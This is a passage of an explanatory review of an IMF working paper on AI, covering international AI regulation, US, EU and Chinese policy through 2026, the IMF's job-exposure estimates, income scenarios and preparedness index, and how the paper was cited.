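Comunale and Manera note that Guerreiro and colleagues expect cooperation on AI rules to be harder when some governments pursue goals other than the well-being of their people. Yet in their conclusion, Comunale and Manera treat countries' contrasting objectives as a reason for more cooperation. Such differences can make an agreement more valuable but also harder to reach. For instance, China's rules prohibit content that goes against "Core Socialist Values", which democracies would not accept as a common standard.

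According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, the governments it compares share the same broad goals, including preventing harm and promoting innovation, but rank them differently. That leaves room for agreements on specific dangers. Identical rules across countries may not be desirable. An article in ProMarket argues that "benign fragmentation", in which countries keep different rules that reflect their values, can work well when compliance is fairly cheap.

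Comunale and Manera recommend international cooperation but do not say which institution or treaty should govern it, or how it would be enforced. They list many existing efforts, such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's voluntary code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration, which the US, China and the EU signed in 2023. They also mention proposals for an international body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. They observe that international efforts had not yet brought national rules closer together.

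Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, renewed the IPCC proposal at the IMF's 2025 annual meetings, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025). The United Nations was also setting up a scientific panel on AI. Such a panel could help governments agree on the risks, which matters if disagreement about risk is as important as Guerreiro and colleagues now think. But it could not stop a country from loosening its rules to attract companies.

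### What governments did next

National rules have continued to diverge. In *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, Fattahi (2026) counted more than 70 countries with AI strategies but only around 27 with binding laws specifically on AI.

President Trump revoked the US order discussed in the review in January 2025, and for a time the US relied mainly on existing law. In June 2026, a new order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. Guerreiro and colleagues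 had described the US in May 2026 as a country that mostly acts after harm occurs, but that description was out of date within weeks.

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both the EU and the US can now keep a model off the market, though they use very different legal powers.

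Talks between the US and China have come closest to the cooperation that Comunale and Manera wanted. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

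## The paper's place in IMF work on AI and how it was received

Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's first deputy managing director, called for cooperation on AI rules before Comunale and Manera did. In *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (2023), published in the IMF's magazine that December, Gopinath warned that conflicting national rules could delay the benefits of AI and deepen rivalries between countries, and proposed global principles that national laws could follow. Two other ideas in the article also appear in the working paper: an expert group modeled on the IPCC, and a check on whether taxes encourage companies to replace workers. Comunale and Manera cite the article when discussing cooperation and risks to financial markets, and they thank Gopinath for comments.

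### Order and authority

On January 14, 2024, the IMF published a staff discussion note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), *Gen-AI*. Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, presented the findings the same day in a blog post, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024). The working paper followed on March 22. The IMF published the staff note on taxes and public spending in June, and two of its economists, Dabla-Norris and de Mooij, introduced that note in a blog post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity*.

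None of these is a decision by the IMF's Executive Board, which represents its member countries. Gopinath and Georgieva wrote as senior managers, so their articles come closest to an official position. The two staff notes and the working paper present only their authors' views, and Comunale and Manera (2024) repeated that disclaimer in their July policy brief.

Staff discussion notes and working papers differ little formally. Both invite comments, but the notes focus on policy. In practice, the January note had much stronger backing than the working paper, because the IMF's chief economist authorized it and the managing director promoted it.

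### How the January note measured exposure

Cazzaniga and colleagues estimate that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. They started with an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), which scores occupations by comparing ten uses of AI, such as image generation, with 52 human abilities. The score gives more weight to abilities that matter more in the occupation. Occupations that score above the median count as highly exposed. The estimate is the share of workers in those occupations, based on employment data for 142 countries.

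The note divides the exposed jobs into two groups by complementarity, using a second index by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023). This index reflects the skills an occupation requires and how likely society is to insist on human control, for example because mistakes are serious. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but judges score high on complementarity because few societies would let AI decide cases unsupervised. Clerical workers score low and are more likely to lose work. Dishwashers have little exposure, so the second index matters little for them.

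| Share of employment | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but a larger share of those jobs are in the vulnerable group, about 70% in low-income countries compared with 55% in advanced economies.

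The exposure totals are easy to misread because the index only ranks occupations against each other. If there were ten occupations, the five with the highest scores would count as exposed, whether AI could do most of their tasks or very few. If 60% of a country's workers were in those five, its exposure would be 60%, and it would still be 60% if AI became twice as good at everything. Readers could easily mistake Georgieva's statement that "about 60 percent of jobs may be impacted by AI" for an estimate of how much work AI can do.

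Comunale and Manera point out that exposure measures are hard to compare because some are only relative, while others report an actual share of tasks. The results can differ greatly. The January note places 33% of employment in advanced economies in its vulnerable group, while Gmyrek and colleagues considered 5.5% at risk in high-income countries.

The note's authors acknowledge other limits. They assume that people in the same occupation do similar tasks everywhere, although the occupation descriptions come from a US database. They also hold the tasks in each job and the size of each sector fixed, so the figures apply to the short and medium term.

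Cazzaniga and colleagues studied past job changes in Brazil and the UK to see how people might adapt. More than a third of graduates who left exposed jobs with low complementarity moved to jobs where AI is more likely to help. Older people who lost their jobs were less likely to find work again within a year. The authors also warned that if clerical and similar jobs lead to better ones, losing them could make it harder for young graduates to start a career. The 2025 US payroll study found a pattern consistent with this warning.

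### Three scenarios for output and income

The note also contains a model of the UK economy in which firms adopt AI to its full potential. In every scenario, labor's share of income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. The scenarios differ in how much AI helps workers in high-complementarity jobs and how much it raises productivity overall.

| Scenario | Rise in output | Effect on incomes |
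|---|---|---|
| Low complementarity | Almost 10% | Wages become more equal, but top earners still gain overall because their investments earn more |
| High complementarity | About the same | Low-income workers lose 2%, and those at the top gain almost 8% |
| High complementarity and high productivity | 16% | Low-income workers gain 2%, and those at the top gain almost 14% |

Wealth inequality rises in all three, because AI raises the return on investments and people with high incomes own most of them. The effect on wages is less certain. Wage inequality falls if AI mostly replaces well-paid workers and rises if it mostly helps them.

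The third scenario supports the note's most hopeful conclusion, that incomes could rise for most workers. But much of that result is assumed, because Cazzaniga and colleagues set the productivity effect so that output per worker grows by close to 1.5 percentage points more each year for ten years, or about 16% in total. The model is more informative about who receives the gains than about their size, although who receives them depends on the UK's distribution of income and wealth and on governments not changing taxes or benefits.

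The figure of 1.5 points is described as at the lower end of the estimates from studies of firms, with a citation to a report by Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. Comunale and Manera cite the same report for a forecast of 1.5 points a year, but also give a McKinsey estimate of only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Their own range for firms starts at zero. Gopinath was more optimistic in December, when she wrote that studies of firms pointed to an average gain of 2 to 3 points a year. The working paper is the most cautious of the three about what the evidence on firms can support.

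### The AI Preparedness Index

Cazzaniga and colleagues also ranked 125 countries by how ready they are for AI. Their index has four parts: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, skills and labor-market policies, and regulation and ethics. According to Georgieva, Singapore, the US and Denmark scored highest.

The part on regulation and ethics measures how well a country's laws can adapt to digital businesses and how effective its government is, not what rules it has for AI. This is how the US could score well on all four parts without a comprehensive AI law. The score also does not reflect whether a country prefers checks before release or liability afterwards, which is the main distinction in the working paper's survey.

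The note bases its advice to different groups of countries on the index. It calls infrastructure and skills "foundational" and recommends that countries lacking them invest there first, while countries that already have them concentrate on innovation and regulation. In support, it shows that infrastructure and skills are closely linked to the size of the digital sector in low-income countries, while regulation and innovation are more closely linked to it in advanced economies. These simple correlations do not prove that the recommended order is right, since a large digital industry may lead a government to improve its laws, or wealth may explain both. The order is still sensible, because better AI laws are of little use to companies without reliable internet access.

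### How the advice differs

Georgieva recommends social safety nets and retraining for vulnerable workers in all countries. She says advanced economies should also promote AI innovation and develop strong regulation, while poorer countries should invest in digital infrastructure and skills. Cazzaniga and colleagues give much the same advice and add that advanced economies should help workers move between jobs.

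The working paper contains no comparable program. Comunale and Manera cite the January note several times, including for its adjusted measure of exposure, its income scenarios and its index. They write that poorer countries will need substantial investment in infrastructure and education to benefit from AI, but do not rank priorities country by country. They add little on safety nets because their section on labor policy concentrates on skills and taxes.

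Comunale and Manera's main addition is the survey of regulation. The January note recommends better regulatory frameworks but describes none in detail, so a government wanting to follow this advice would learn more about its options from the working paper.

Cazzaniga and colleagues treat regulation mainly as a way to build trust, which should encourage people to use AI, but Comunale and Manera cite research suggesting that regulation can reduce both AI adoption and innovation in general. Both effects are possible, and the balance probably depends on the rule. A requirement to test medical software might reassure hospitals enough to buy it, while a paperwork requirement for every small AI tool might only raise costs. Comunale and Manera's call for studies of how rules affect firms is therefore a useful correction to the note, which recommends stronger regulatory frameworks without estimating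 their cost.

### Who cites the paper

RePEc, an index of economics research, listed 15 works citing Comunale and Manera as of May 9, 2026. It lists about 30 for *Gen-AI*, counting different versions of a work once. The gap is smaller than the difference in publicity might suggest. Both counts leave out much policy and legal writing.

By their titles, the works citing Comunale and Manera fall into these groups:

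- Eight are about jobs, productivity, the adoption of AI or its wider economic effects. They include a World Bank study of workers' exposure in low- and middle-income countries.
- Three concern rules or competition: Hagiu and Wright on competition policy, Mirishli on financial services, and Lu on limits for false statements by AI models.
- Two are about finance and central banking. Danielsson and Uthemann write about financial crises, and a Banque de France paper reviews the use of text analysis by central banks.
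- The other two deal with entrepreneurship and the history of IT consulting.

The review therefore seems to have reached economists more than specialists in regulation, although a title does not reveal why an author cited it.

Misch and colleagues' 2025 paper on Europe cites Comunale and Manera's review for the claim that firms adopting older kinds of AI saw smaller but still significant productivity gains. This makes the review sound more positive than it is, since Comunale and Manera call the evidence inconclusive.

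The other case is Marconi's *AI Governance and Geopolitical Challenges* (2025), published by the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian foreign-policy institute. Marconi cites the review once, for a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 14% in North America and 26% in China by 2030. The review's section on productivity and growth contains no such regional forecast. Marconi also compares EU, US and Chinese rules but does not cite the review there, although it has most to offer on that subject. The two comparisons differ on liability after harm, which Marconi associates with the US. Comunale and Manera list it under China and describe the US approach as one of guidelines.

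The works citing *Gen-AI* come more often from central banks and international organizations, including the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of Italy, the Bank of Japan and the International Labour Organization. Several estimate exposure in a particular country, such as Italy or Ireland. Part of the difference in citations may arise because the note offers a method and an index that other researchers can reuse. IMF staff have since used the index to compare European countries. A literature review offers less to build on and dates quickly. In 2026 Le Quesne and colleagues covered the same two subjects for New Zealand's government without citing the working paper, though they cited some of the same studies, including those by Guerreiro and colleagues and Kretschmer and colleagues.

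### Press coverage and criticism

Much of the publicity for the IMF's work on AI in early 2024 concerned Georgieva's blog post. The news agency IPS republished it two days later as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024), and the Malaysian newspaper Selangor Journal carried a report on it by the Chinese agency Xinhua. These articles are not evidence of how the working paper was received, since it came out two months after the post.

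None of the 15 works in the index has a title that suggests a reply to or critique of the review. Misch and colleagues and Marconi cite it briefly and do not dispute its conclusions. This is weak evidence of agreement, since authors who want a single figure have little reason to assess the whole paper. The most detailed relevant criticism is of the studies the review summarizes, such as Zwick and others' objections to the 2020 paper on taxes and automation.

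### What the IMF did next

Later IMF work addresses some of the questions raised in the review. The clearest example is the paper on Europe, which estimates how regulation might reduce productivity gains, one of the effects that Comunale and Manera wanted economists to study.

IMF staff have also continued to study the size of AI's economic effects. Three of the January note's authors contributed to another working paper on AI, by Li, Melina and colleagues (2025). In April 2026 the IMF published Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues' *Global economic and financial implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws lessons from a scenario-planning exercise. Scenario planning is a reasonable response to the uncertainty the review describes, but it does not supply the missing data on tasks and costs.

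The IMF's forecasts have stayed cautious. According to Le Quesne and colleagues, the IMF suggested in its January 2026 outlook that AI would have only a minor effect on the world economy in the medium term. This is compatible with the 16% rise in output in the January note's most favorable scenario, because that scenario assumes that firms adopt AI fully, and the outlook covers only the next few years.

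In public, Georgieva has kept mainly to the themes of the January note. In an interview with Business Today (2026), she called worker displacement a particular risk and warned of a growing gap between "the haves and the have-nots". At a summit in Dubai, she urged governments to protect workers at risk of being left behind, according to Channel Africa's *IMF Chief urges policymakers to prepare for AI's economic disruption, opportunities*.

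Market power and regulation remain on the IMF's agenda. Slides by Spilimbergo, an IMF economist thanked in both 2024 papers, list them as topics alongside jobs, inequality and preparedness.
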